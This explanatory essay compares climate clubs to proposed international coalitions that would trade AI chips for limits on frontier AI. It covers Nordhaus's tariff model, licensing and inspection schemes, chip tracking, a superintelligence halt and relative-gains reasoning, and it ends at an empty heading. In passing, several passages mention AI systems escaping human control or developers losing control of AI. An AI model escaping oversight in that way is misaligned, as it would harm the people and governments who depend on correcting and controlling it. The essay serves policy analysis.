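# Would states that see frontier AI as decisive accept limits in exchange for chips and other AI inputs?

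## How a climate club makes joining cheaper than staying out

A climate club is a group of countries that agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put a tariff on goods from countries that have not agreed to it, to push them to join. *Climate Clubs* (2015), by the Yale economist William Nordhaus, sets out the best-known version and estimates which regions would join. Some writers on AI governance have since proposed a similar club for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Its members would accept common limits on these systems and refuse to supply advanced chips and other inputs to states that stayed out. It is far from clear that this would persuade a state that expects frontier AI to decide who dominates militarily or economically. This section starts with climate because economists have quantified the case for and against joining.

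### Free-riding

Climate agreements suffer from free-riding, in which a country enjoys a benefit that others pay for. A country that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost, while most of the benefit, less damage from warming, goes to people elsewhere. It also benefits from other countries' cuts even if it makes none. Treaties bind only the states that consent to them, so a country that looks after its own income can do little and leave the cuts to others.

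Nordhaus calculates how little countries would do on their own. In his model, a country's welfare is its output, minus what it spends on cutting emissions (abatement), minus the climate damage it suffers. The social cost of carbon, γ, is the damage that one more ton of carbon dioxide does to the whole world. The country's share of world output is θ, which in this simple version is also its share of the damage. Acting alone, the country cuts emissions until avoiding one more ton would cost it θγ, the harm that ton does at home. The efficient price for the world is γ, so ten equal countries acting alone would each price carbon at a tenth of the efficient level. Using the actual sizes of national economies, Nordhaus gets a world average of about 12 percent of the efficient price.

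An ordinary climate treaty achieves little more than countries acting alone. Two countries can both gain by setting a carbon price equal to the combined damage that a ton of emissions does to them. But each new member raises the price the group ought to charge, which widens the gap between that price and the one a member would choose alone. Before long, some member does better by leaving and still benefiting from the others' emissions cuts. In a model with identical countries, Nordhaus finds that only coalitions of two or three are stable. When he started his fuller model from the countries that took on binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, with no penalty for leaving, every run ended with countries acting alone.

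### The American decision in billions of dollars

Nordhaus proposes raising the cost of staying outside the club. Members commit to a common minimum carbon price at home, through either a tax or tradable permits. They put a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members and no penalty tariff on each other. The tariff does not depend on how much carbon went into the goods, because a duty on carbon content would miss most emissions. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 percent of the electricity it generates, so such a duty would barely affect its coal-fired power stations.

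In his worked example, the target price is $25 a ton, the other high-income countries are already in the club, and the United States is deciding whether to join. The figures below are in billions of 2011 dollars a year, and damage avoided is measured against a world with no abatement.

| | Abatement | Damage avoided | Trade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff, US outside | −0.3 | +7.3 | 0 | +7.0 |
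| No tariff, US inside | −11.9 | +10.7 | 0 | −1.2 |
| 4% tariff, US outside | −0.3 | +7.3 | −15.6 | −8.6 |
| 4% tariff, US inside | −11.9 | +10.7 | +36.7 | +35.5 |

Without a tariff, the United States would spend $11.6 billion more on abatement if it joined and would avoid $3.4 billion in climate damage at home. Joining would leave it $8.2 billion worse off, so it stays out, even though Nordhaus estimates that its extra emissions do about $16 billion of harm to other countries.

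A 4 percent tariff adds gains and losses to the trade column without changing the climate columns. Outside the club, the United States loses 15.6 billion, mainly because the members' tariffs worsen its terms of trade. Inside, it levies the tariff on the remaining outsiders and gains 36.7 billion. Joining therefore improves its trade result by 52.3 billion, which leaves a net gain of 44.1 billion after subtracting the 8.2 billion that joining would cost without the tariff.

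In the simple form of the joining condition, a state joins only if the penalty it avoids by doing so is larger than its net cost of compliance. The net cost is what the state spends on complying minus what it gains from its own compliance.

The 52.3 billion "penalty" in the American example somewhat overstates the incentive to join, because 36.7 billion of it is profit from taxing outsiders, which disappears as they join. The remaining 15.6 billion, the loss the United States avoids by joining, would still be enough. The margin is smaller with a 2 percent tariff and every other region already in the club. Nordhaus estimates that the United States would then lose about 10 billion a year by staying out. He treats the damage from each ton as constant, so the net cost of joining is still 8.2 billion whoever else is in. The United States would therefore join, but it would be less than 2 billion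 a year better off than if it stayed out.

### When the penalty is worth bearing

Nordhaus ran his model, which divides the world into 15 regions, on 44 combinations of target carbon price and tariff. With no tariff, no region joins at any carbon price. At a target price of $25 a ton, a tariff of 2 or 3 percent brings in every region. At $50, a 5 percent tariff secures more than 90 percent of the possible gains from cooperation. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff, the highest he tried, does not bring in every region, and at middling tariffs the average carbon price across the world is lower than with a $50 target.

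This happens because a higher target carbon price raises the cost of joining but not the tariff penalty for staying out. A large country that suffers a tenth of the world's climate damage has to raise its carbon price from $2.50 to $25 when the target is $25, and from $10 to $100 when the target is $100. The required cut in emissions rises from 18 to 72 percent. In the simple version of the model, abatement cost rises with the square of the cut, so four times the cut costs sixteen times as much. As a rough guide, that would raise the American net cost from $8.2 billion to about $131 billion. The tariff does the same harm to an exporter at either target, because that harm doesn't depend on the carbon price.

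Most countries then prefer to pay the tariff. A tariff that only a few countries levy covers little of anyone's trade, so each country that stays out makes staying out cheaper for the next. In some of the $100 runs, membership never settles. At a 9 percent tariff, for example, regions keep joining and leaving, and the club has about four members on average.

This matters more for the AI proposals than the success at $25 does. If compliance costs enough, a state can choose to accept a penalty it knows is real. Stricter demands on members can then produce less restraint worldwide than modest ones. The point at which a state refuses to join also varies. Across all the combinations with a tariff, Canada joins in 88 percent, the United States in 70, China in 63, India in 53 and South Africa in 45. Countries that emit a lot of carbon per dollar of output, or that trade little, are the hardest to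 bring in.

A bigger tariff does not always fix this. Bourany (2025), in *The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements*, notes that a country can lose no more from exclusion than it gains from trade, so beyond some point a higher tariff adds nothing. He calculates that the world would do best with a carbon price of $110 a ton, a 50 percent tariff, and a club that leaves out Russia and other former Soviet countries, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran. The big oil and gas exporters among them are relatively closed to other trade and would join only if the carbon price were very low. His later estimates, in an abstract for Columbia University's *Sustainable Development Seminar* (2025), are $120 and a 90 percent tariff, with Russia, the Gulf countries and Nigeria outside. If nobody could free-ride, the best carbon price would be $200.

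In Bourany's model, a different penalty, a tariff on the holdouts' oil and gas exports, did get them to join. The club could then include every country and set a higher carbon price. A coalition's leverage over a particular state therefore depends a good deal on what it threatens to take away, as well as on how harsh it is willing to be.

### Why a tariff suits the job

The tariff works partly because it comes from outside the climate problem. Members could in principle punish a free-rider by polluting more themselves, but they would suffer from the extra warming too, and a large group has trouble keeping up a threat that hurts its own members. Nordhaus compares the tariff to a duty on imports from a country that breaks a whaling treaty. Such a duty works because market access is valuable enough that members can use it to secure cooperation on an unrelated issue.

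The tariff also benefits the countries that levy it, which is unusual for a sanction. *Boon or Bane?* (Hagen and Schneider, 2017) explains that when a large importer taxes foreign goods, it buys fewer of them, so the foreign price falls and the importer gets more goods for the same quantity of exports. The tariff also prevents some beneficial trades, but that loss grows with the square of the tariff while the gain grows in proportion to it, so a low tariff leaves the importer better off. Nordhaus estimates that an extra 1 percent American tariff on Chinese goods raises US national income by 0.1 percent and lowers China's by 0.018 percent. European sanctions on Russian energy companies, by contrast, are likely to raise energy prices in Europe. A government that loses money from its own sanctions always has a reason to drop them, and a coalition that refuses to sell chips is in that position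 because it gives up the sales.

Finally, the tariff continues for as long as a country stays out. Nordhaus models a single period but allows it to be read as a game that repeats with the same payoffs, so the American loss of 15.6 billion recurs every year. Any gains the country makes from cheap coal in the meantime do not end the harm from the tariff.

### What Nordhaus assumed away

Nordhaus's club is an idealised model, and its most criticised assumption is that outsiders do not retaliate. He supposes that governments would rewrite trade law to permit the club's penalty tariff and forbid retaliation against it. Hagen and Schneider let outsiders respond with their own tariffs and found that the outcome depends on the club's size. Below a certain size, retaliation harms members more than the club's tariffs benefit them, and membership becomes less attractive than it would be with no tariffs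 at all. Above that size, the tariffs hold the club together. Having no club is also always a stable outcome, so somebody has to assemble a large group before the tariff threat can work. Bourany likewise finds that retaliation makes a costly club harder to hold together, but that a large enough club can force outsiders to join by threatening to escalate a trade war.

Large countries have market power, and the United States has a great deal of it. Hagen and Schneider call both Europe and the United States indispensable members in *Trade sanctions can harm cooperation on climate protection*, a summary of the published version of their study. Their earlier draft cites a 2017 finding by Christoph Böhringer and Thomas Rutherford that even a trade war would not be a credible threat against the United States.

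The most detailed recent test, *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025), is more favorable to the idea. It also allows for retaliation. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour choose some founding members, let the other countries decide in rounds whether to join, and raise the carbon price until a country stays out. With the EU as the only founder, every country joins at prices up to $36 a ton. The highest price at which every country joins rises to $53 with the EU and the United States as founders, and to $89 with China as a third.

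In the EU-US case, Canada, Brazil, South Korea and Turkey are among the first to join because they trade so much with the founders. Each new member makes staying out more expensive, and Australia and India join last. So retaliation does not break up a club with big enough founders, but the club's demands are still modest. The study puts the social cost of carbon at $156 a ton, and even the $89 club cuts world emissions by only 28 percent, against 41 percent under ideal pricing.

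Two of those three clubs need the United States as a founder, and expecting that looks optimistic at the moment. On December 4, 2026, governments at the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, ended a week of talks without agreeing on a carbon price for ships. MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) reports that the United States and Saudi Arabia strongly opposed any mandatory price, and traces the deadlock to a delay in 2025 that followed American pressure. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) says most countries backed the core of the design. The talks sought a rule for the whole industry, with no club tariff behind it, so they don't test Nordhaus's mechanism. But they show that a powerful state can stop a scheme from starting, an option missing from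 his model, where countries can only join or stay out once the terms are set.

Nordhaus also rules out side payments, so members cannot pay a reluctant state to join. He worries that bargaining over the gains would never end. If three regions split 300 units equally, two of them can propose taking 110 each and leaving the third with 80. A club can reward members in other ways, though. *Long Coalition Leads to Shrink?* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) models a club whose members share technology that makes them more productive, instead of sanctioning outsiders. In theory the reward and the sanction are equally strong, but in the paper's simulations the reward held larger coalitions together. That is encouraging for a coalition whose main asset is access to technology. But the coalitions still shrank as the world warmed, because the gains from free-riding grew faster than the gains from cooperating.

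Nordhaus's model leaves out rivalry for power. Each country maximises its own economic welfare and is indifferent to anyone else's, so the United States joins for the 44.1 billion it gains, however much China gains. Nordhaus does mention military alliances as successful clubs whose members gain peace and survival, but his calculations cover only trade, abatement and climate damage. A country that rejects the carbon price gets cheaper energy and has to pay a tariff, but it doesn't gain the power to dictate terms to the countries that accepted.

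## What proposed AI coalitions would require and withhold

Several researchers and company leaders have proposed AI coalitions with the same outline as Nordhaus's climate club. Nordhaus could express members' obligations as a single number, the carbon price, but the requirements in the AI proposals vary widely. Some would require members to test AI systems for danger before release, which leading companies already do to some extent. The most demanding would stop members from building more capable systems, possibly for decades. The proposals also differ on whether China, the main rival of the United States in AI, could join.

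### Testing and security rules

The lightest limits resemble the rules for civil aviation. A United Nations agency audits how well each state oversees its airlines, and the United States can bar the airlines of a country that falls short. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar system for AI, in which an International AI Organization would certify countries whose regulators enforce an agreed minimum standard and leave those regulators to deal with companies.

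Trager and colleagues sketch one version of the standard. A company would need a license to train a model using more than a set amount of computation, for example 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. It would tell the regulator beforehand which data and chips it planned to use, and either the company or an outside evaluator would assess the risks. Large data centers would also need licenses, and would have to account for the AI chips they bought, protect models from theft and refuse to serve unlicensed developers.

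An uncertified country could face two penalties. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from that country, and they could also stop selling it chips and AI models. The import ban is closer to Nordhaus's tariff because both limit access to members' markets, although a ban raises no revenue. Trager and colleagues suggest making certification conditional on imposing both penalties. A member that kept trading with an outsider would then risk its own certificate, so enforcement would be the default instead of something each government had to decide to start.

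Trager and colleagues expect states to join for protection from dangerous AI and for access to a large market with consistent rules. Access to AI exports is less certain. Governments already restrict AI technology for other reasons, and they say certification would probably be necessary for receiving it but not sufficient. Members could still refuse to sell chips to a country that met every standard. This matters most for China, the main target of the existing controls.

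*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes similar rules but offers members more in return. Each member state would hold its frontier developers to safety standards aimed only at catastrophic risks, such as an AI system helping someone engineer a pathogen or escaping human control. The agreement would not cover models without dangerous capabilities. Members would deny outsiders advanced chips, the machines that make them, large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of high-risk models. Weights are the numerical values a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy. Members that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to the same inputs.

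The states that profit most from AI would also have to share the benefits, especially with poorer members. O'Keefe suggests subsidised access to models, computing capacity to run them, or cash. Nordhaus ruled out such payments. O'Keefe thinks that states will want compensation for the burden of regulation and that China may offer them technology with fewer conditions. He also warns that a state might collect the chips and models and then leave the coalition.

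Compliance at this level looks cheap. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) points out that only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, and expects complying to cost them a small fraction of what they spend on development. A country with no such companies gives up almost nothing. Trager and colleagues would even let it hand monitoring of its firms to the international organisation, which would save it the expense of a specialised agency. The climate comparison works reasonably well here, because members lose some money and time, as they do under a modest carbon price, and an ordinary trade penalty could outweigh that loss.

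### The exemption for military AI

The cost is low partly because Trager and colleagues cover only civilian AI, which they define as everything except systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. They focus on civilian AI because private companies were building most of the leading systems and governments were already discussing rules for those companies. In 2022, American firms invested about $47 billion in AI, compared with about $3 billion from the US government. Trager and colleagues also did not want civilian rules to wait for arms control, which is slow and often fails.

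The exemption makes joining much easier for a state that cares about military dominance. It could certify its companies, keep its access to foreign markets and run a military program without limits. But its rivals could do the same, so the agreement would give it little reassurance about the threat it fears most. Trager and colleagues hope that civilian rules will spread to military AI, because armed forces depend on civilian technology and inspectors will learn methods they can later apply to military systems.

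That dependence also makes the boundary hard to maintain. According to *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American AI developer Anthropic, China's army already buys commercial AI systems, including models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Limits on DeepSeek would therefore slow the army too. The Chinese government could avoid this by taking the work in-house, where the civilian rules would not apply. O'Keefe similarly thinks his own plan would work best if private companies did most frontier development, and he worries that governments would find it harder to limit their own projects than to regulate a company.

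### Inspectors and chip tracking

Belfield's coalition would monitor its members more closely, through an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The agency would monitor companies and data centers directly, whereas Trager and colleagues' organisation would do so only at a state's request. Members would start with common safety tests. Later they would assess the risks of frontier models before training began, report on activity in their largest data centers and perhaps admit international inspectors.

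The penalty comes from a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose parties may not export nuclear material to states that lack international safeguards. Members of Belfield's coalition would likewise refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. Members could sell other chips freely. Belfield and his co-authors estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips, so the rule would not affect most of the industry.

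Members would have to accept close tracking of the chips they imported. Belfield wants each chip to have a unique identity in a shared registry, with random audits to catch smuggling. Later chips might confirm their location by how fast they answered a coded signal, or stop working unless another party kept renewing its approval. Belfield presents remote approval as a way to switch off smuggled chips, but it would also mean that an importing state was building its AI industry on hardware somebody else could disable. A government that distrusts the coalition would surely see that as a drawback.

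Accepting inspection can also reveal a country's secrets in a way that adopting a carbon price does not. Trager and colleagues fear that states would use a monitoring body to find out what a rival's best companies can do, which is one reason their proposal leaves inspection to national regulators. Belfield notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. Belfield proposes limiting inspectors to randomly chosen chips or racks, which they would examine only for tampering with the monitoring equipment.

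Belfield's proposal needs only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to begin with, whose companies dominate advanced chip production. He expects them to take part because of their ties to the United States, their concern about Chinese capabilities and their fear of unsafe AI. They would also have little interest in supplying a "compute haven" that attracted developers with lax rules. Other states would join to keep buying chips, which he thinks go out of date too quickly for stockpiling to be much of an alternative. He accepts that large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent the arrangement.

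### A cap that moves

Testing and inspection allow a state to keep advancing as long as its systems seem safe, but in practice they could turn into a cap. Belfield suggests that risk assessments may grow into a rule that regulators must approve a frontier training run before it starts. If regulators could not be convinced that the next generation of models was safe, progress would stop at the current one.

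Trager and colleagues mention a more direct version, a strict cap on the computing power anyone may use to train a model. Capability tends to rise smoothly with computing power, so the cap would help manage the risk from models much larger than any built before. Frontier models cost so much to train that a carefully designed cap would affect only the leading companies.

Such a cap would have to change over time. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations, so Trager and colleagues say regulators would need to adjust their licensing threshold. Belfield expects the thresholds for extra scrutiny to rise so that they still cover only a few frontier systems. A coalition could lower its cap when algorithms improved, or raise it once developers had shown that their safeguards were adequate, but rival states would have to agree on each change.

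A cap would also affect states unequally. The leader would reach it first and have to wait, while states further back could keep advancing up to it, so the leader would lose part of its lead. Unlike a testing fee, this loss would matter more to a state the more it valued being ahead.

A state also can't assume that light limits will stay light. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei recommends testing AI models much as regulators test aircraft and letting governments block the release of models that fail. He adds that more aggressive rules may become necessary, perhaps fairly soon, if the most powerful systems come to resemble nuclear materials that could be made into weapons. Trager and colleagues also want standards to change quickly as the technology develops. A state that joined because today's tests were easy to meet would have to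 guess what the coalition would require in five years.

### A halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the strictest limits. It would halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believe superintelligence could cause human extinction if developers build it before they know how to control it. The halt would last until that danger had passed, which they think might take decades.

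Their draft agreement bans training any new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the computing power that Belfield gives for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Trager and colleagues would require only a license at that level. Under the draft agreement, training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and developers could use only approved methods. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips. People could keep using existing AI models.

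Members would also ban research into better ways of training general AI systems. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so a limit on computing power alone would steadily weaken. After four years at that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve what initially took about 8 × 10²⁵. To enforce the research ban, governments would rely on interviews with researchers, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research.

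Members would deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to states that stayed out. If an outsider tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and then take stronger steps to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues insist on worldwide coverage because a partial halt would not last. They estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China paused too, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years.

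The exchange of restraint for chips is weaker in this plan than in the others, because members could not use the chips to train frontier models and would mainly gain the ability to run AI at roughly today's level. Scher and colleagues do not expect that benefit to bring in the United States and China, which would found the coalition and each hold a veto on its governing council. The plan relies instead on both governments' fear of extinction, though Scher and colleagues concede that neither was worried enough in mid-2025. They expect American and Chinese influence to persuade nearly all other states to join, helped by offers of security and access to AI infrastructure, and by economic sanctions where necessary.

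The agreement's proponents acknowledge that it would give up useful AI capabilities, impose losses on industry and financial markets, risk leaks of sensitive information and end the American lead. In Nordhaus's model, a stricter club imposes more of the same kind of cost on members, and a large enough trade penalty can in principle offset that cost. A state that expects frontier AI to decide who dominates would see a halt differently, as giving up its own chance of dominance in exchange for a promise that nobody else would achieve it either.

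### Coalitions meant to outcompete a rival

Scher and colleagues put China at the center of their coalition, and Trager and colleagues would certify any country that met the standard. O'Keefe would admit most states willing to follow the rules, but leaves open whether members must be democracies. All of these plans use denial to persuade outsiders to accept the coalition's limits, while other proposals use it to keep a rival behind.

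Amodei has argued for this approach since 2024, when his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure the AI supply chain, advance quickly, and block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The democracies would use AI to gain military superiority and would share the benefits of AI with a growing group of countries that supported their strategy of promoting democracy. Their isolated adversaries would eventually do better to stop competing, so they could receive those benefits and avoid fighting a stronger opponent.

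This does include an offer to the rival, but the rival would have to concede the contest to get chips; passing safety tests or admitting inspectors would not be enough. A government that still hoped to win would have little reason to accept.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei opposed selling chips, chipmaking tools or data centers to the Chinese Communist Party and named no conditions under which he would allow it. He expects the critical period for powerful AI to come within a few years, while China still cannot make enough frontier chips. A Chinese promise to test its AI models would not affect that reasoning. He also fears that China could use powerful AI to make its surveillance state permanent and to dominate other countries.

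Anthropic's 2028 paper sets a goal of a 12-to-24-month lead in frontier capabilities. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but argues that they will go best if the United States is far ahead. It also argues that a close race would make companies on both sides less willing to delay a release for safety testing and governments less willing to regulate. This is a serious argument for a lead, though Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that the controls hold back. But if the purpose is to stay one or two years ahead, there is no room for an exchange, because selling chips to China would defeat that purpose even if China complied with every safety rule.

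The strategy also has critics in the United States. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark calls it fundamentally flawed and against American security interests. He reports that some people in American and allied circles privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". Chinese officials are unlikely to view it more favorably.

Amodei's June 2026 essay is more welcoming to countries in between. Members of his proposed coalition would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries, a broader bargain than Pax Silica, a US-led group that cooperates on AI supply chains. They would also coordinate their safety rules and help defend one another. The coalition would begin with democracies and then admit less closely aligned countries willing to meet its standards, ideally until it included the whole world. But members would have to reject AI-powered repression. This condition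 would demand more of a one-party state than safety testing would, because the state would have to change how it governs and not just how its companies develop AI. Amodei offers a hesitant middle power a real bargain, but China's government would have to give up methods of control that it already uses.

Belfield's scheme falls between the inclusive and competitive kinds of coalition. He acknowledges that it might antagonise China, but replies that the export controls in force when he was writing cut off all of China's access to advanced chips. The Secure Chips Agreement would at least let China regain access if others could verify its assurances. That would improve on unconditional denial, because Beijing would have something to gain from accepting inspection.

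Countries would need to go through the International AI Agency to get the certificate that lets them buy chips, but Belfield thinks the agency is more likely to consist of American allies without China. He cites hostility between the two countries, Chinese objections to the chip controls and Western fears of espionage. He even sees an advantage in leaving China out, since the allies' existing chip controls could then encourage other countries to take part. If it were left out, China could follow all the agency's rules and still have no way to get the certificate.

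## What a state gives up by accepting limits on frontier AI

In Nordhaus's model, joining the climate club without a tariff costs the United States $8.2 billion a year, whatever China does. Limits on frontier AI also impose ordinary burdens like this, since companies must pay for safety tests, wait for approval and host inspectors. But a limit can also change a state's position relative to its rivals, and a government that expects AI to determine which state dominates would worry far more about that.

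One rule can reduce both a state's revenue and its lead over rivals. If a state holds back every new model for three months of testing, its companies lose three months of sales, which an accountant could estimate reasonably well. Finke (2026) estimates in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States adopted the rule and Chinese developers carried on as before, it would lose almost half of that lead. If Chinese developers also waited three months, the United States would keep its lead and lose only the sales.

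Inspection can also weaken a state's strategic position by exposing its secrets. In 2026 Anthropic voluntarily gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, unusual access to its internal data. But before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A government would presumably hide more from an international inspectorate in which its main rival had a vote.

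### Relative gains

Political scientists call a gain measured against a rival's gain a relative gain. A government may turn down a deal that makes it richer if the deal makes a dangerous rival richer still, because the rival could spend the difference on weapons. In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco put this into a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own payoff, W is its rival's, and k is how much the state minds being behind. Nordhaus's countries have a k of zero, so they care only about their own payoffs. Suppose a limit on AI costs any state that accepts it 10 units of income. If two rivals both accept it, the gap between them stays the same and each is 10 worse off, however large k is. If only one accepts it, that state loses 10 and also falls 10 behind. With k at 5, its total loss is 60, of which 10 is lost income and 50 comes from falling behind.

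The value of k depends on who the other state is. The United States has little to fear from a richer Canada, so it would lose little strategically by accepting a limit that Canada ignored, but it would lose more if China ignored the limit.

Grieco's formula suits rivals that gain or lose a little ground each year. If one of them could win outright, it is easier to work with chances. A state's strategic stake is how much better it expects to do if it prevails over its rivals in AI than if it does not. The cost of a limit is then:

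total cost = ordinary cost + (chance of prevailing without the limit − chance with it) × strategic stake

The table below uses invented numbers, with an ordinary cost of 10 and a stake of 1,000.

| | Chance without limit | Chance with limit | Strategic cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, both bound | 50% | 50% | 0 | 10 |
| Equal rivals, only this state bound | 50% | 20% | 300 | 310 |
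| Leader, when a shared cap lets the follower catch up | 70% | 50% | 200 | 210 |
| Follower, under the same cap | 30% | 50% | −200 | −190 |

The first two rows describe the same tests, delays and inspections, but the state loses 31 times as much in the second because its rival has escaped the limit. The loss depends just as much on the value of prevailing. If prevailing were worth only 10 units, the state would lose 13 under the one-sided limit, and a modest trade penalty could outweigh that loss.

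States that accept limits give up more when some countries remain outside the agreement, because one of those countries could overtake them. Finke considers an agreement between China and the NATO countries in which an outsider, previously well behind, gets enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit. He recommends letting members withdraw on four months' notice, so that they could resume development before the outsider overtook them. Four months is about how long the fastest frontier data center so far took to build.

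*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the same problem as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, even though both would be better off if both cooperated. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent people at every cognitive task. People who favor racing rank a state's outcomes roughly as 4 for racing while the rival holds back, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 for holding back alone, so racing is better whatever the rival does. The paper argues that a race is more dangerous than its supporters think, partly because developers could lose control of AI, and lowers the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1. Because 1 is still better than 0, racing remains the better choice. On this ranking, fear of a race makes an agreement more attractive but does not remove the temptation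 to break it.

### Leaders and followers

A shared limit treats the two sides equally only if it keeps their relative positions the same, but a fixed cap lets the follower catch up. In the last two rows of the table, this moves 200 units from the leader to the follower. The follower would want to join even if the coalition offered it no chips. The leader would need an inducement worth at least 210, but it probably makes the chips itself.

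Other limits disadvantage the follower. A rule that let each state keep the models and computing power it already had, but not add to them, would preserve the gap. A follower that expected to overtake the leader, or that could not tolerate being permanently second, would object. The leader might welcome the rule, unless it thought its lead was about to grow.

A complete halt needs a slightly different calculation, because nobody wins. Most states would probably like such a stand-off less than winning and much more than being dominated. Suppose winning is worth 250 more than a stand-off and losing is worth 750 less, which keeps the stake at 1,000. A leader with a 70 percent chance of winning then expects a race to leave it 50 worse off than a halt would (0.7 × 250 − 0.3 × 750), so it should accept the halt if the burden of complying is less than 50. With a 90 percent chance, it expects to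 gain 150 from racing and should refuse. The break-even point is 75 percent. The follower, with a 30 percent chance, expects to lose 450 by racing and should be keen to stop.

A leader may therefore accept a halt if losing would be bad enough, but it becomes less willing as it grows more confident of winning. Finke similarly suggests that small changes in the gap between the leader and the follower may change what states want from an agreement. This makes an agreement hard to time, because the leader is easiest to persuade when it doubts that it will win, which is also when the follower has most reason to think it can still catch up.

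Accepting limits on AI also means giving up more than arms control requires. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, point out that a country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on housing or schools, while a country that gives up more capable AI also gives up the medical research and economic growth it might have brought. They call AI disarmament a "nonstarter" for this reason. A state would forgo these possible benefits even if every rival complied, and the loss would be large under a halt that lasted decades.

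Goldstein and Salib would rather have the United States and China share the technology. The two governments would pool their AI investment in a joint laboratory, give each side its own version of every model, and split the computing power for running them roughly equally. The equal split matters because a country that could run only one ten-thousandth as many copies as its rival would gain little from having the same model. In principle, both countries would keep the economic benefits and neither would fall behind.

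With sharing, the follower would lose nothing strategically by accepting limits, but the leader would still give up its lead in return for protection against losing it later. Goldstein and Salib say that peace requires only "giving up a shot at ruling the world", but a government that thinks it has a good shot would care most about that loss.

### The case that AI is decisive

How much a state gives up depends mainly on whether AI could give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. Definitions differ on how long the lead must last. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, require that the state could sustain it indefinitely. Having the upper hand for two years would still be very valuable to a country, but its rivals could hope to recover.

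Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang give an influential account of why the lead might be decisive in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that superintelligence would speed up every kind of military research at once, giving its owner many new weapons at about the same time. They call sole possession of superintelligence a strategic monopoly. One of the new weapons might be a cyberweapon able to disable a rival's critical infrastructure without warning. Others might find nuclear submarines or intercept missiles, which would weaken the rival's ability to retaliate.

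They do not recommend racing for a monopoly. They expect that a rival who saw it coming would sabotage or attack the project, since waiting would mean accepting domination. But this advice also assumes that a monopoly would bring dominance, and it gives governments little reason to think that finishing second would be safe.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* compares this situation with a nuclear stand-off. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple condition for when a nuclear first strike would pay. Let π be the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of making the attempt. A state that can survive by waiting should strike only if the prize is worth more than:

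V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If a strike has a 10 percent chance of success and the attempt causes the attacker no other losses, the prize has to be worth more than nine times the damage from retaliation. The threat of retaliation therefore makes waiting attractive. In the paper's AI race, the state that comes second cannot retaliate and ends up with almost nothing. Waiting also does not protect it from a catastrophe if its rival keeps building. A one-sided limit would then be close to surrender. A mutual limit changes the calculation because the rival waits too. However, the model depends heavily on its assumption that the winner dominates completely.

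A discovery announced in December 2026 suggests why a state would want certain capabilities first. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies told the US government before the public and kept their methods secret. A government that learned of such a weakness before its rivals did could protect its own networks first, and might be able to read other countries' messages in the meantime.

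That advantage would be limited. The companies saw no immediate danger to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect newer American encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Other states can adopt those standards, although an adversary might still be able to read messages it had already intercepted. But a state that had accepted a cap on frontier models would reasonably worry that others might make the next such discovery.

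### Whether a lead compounds

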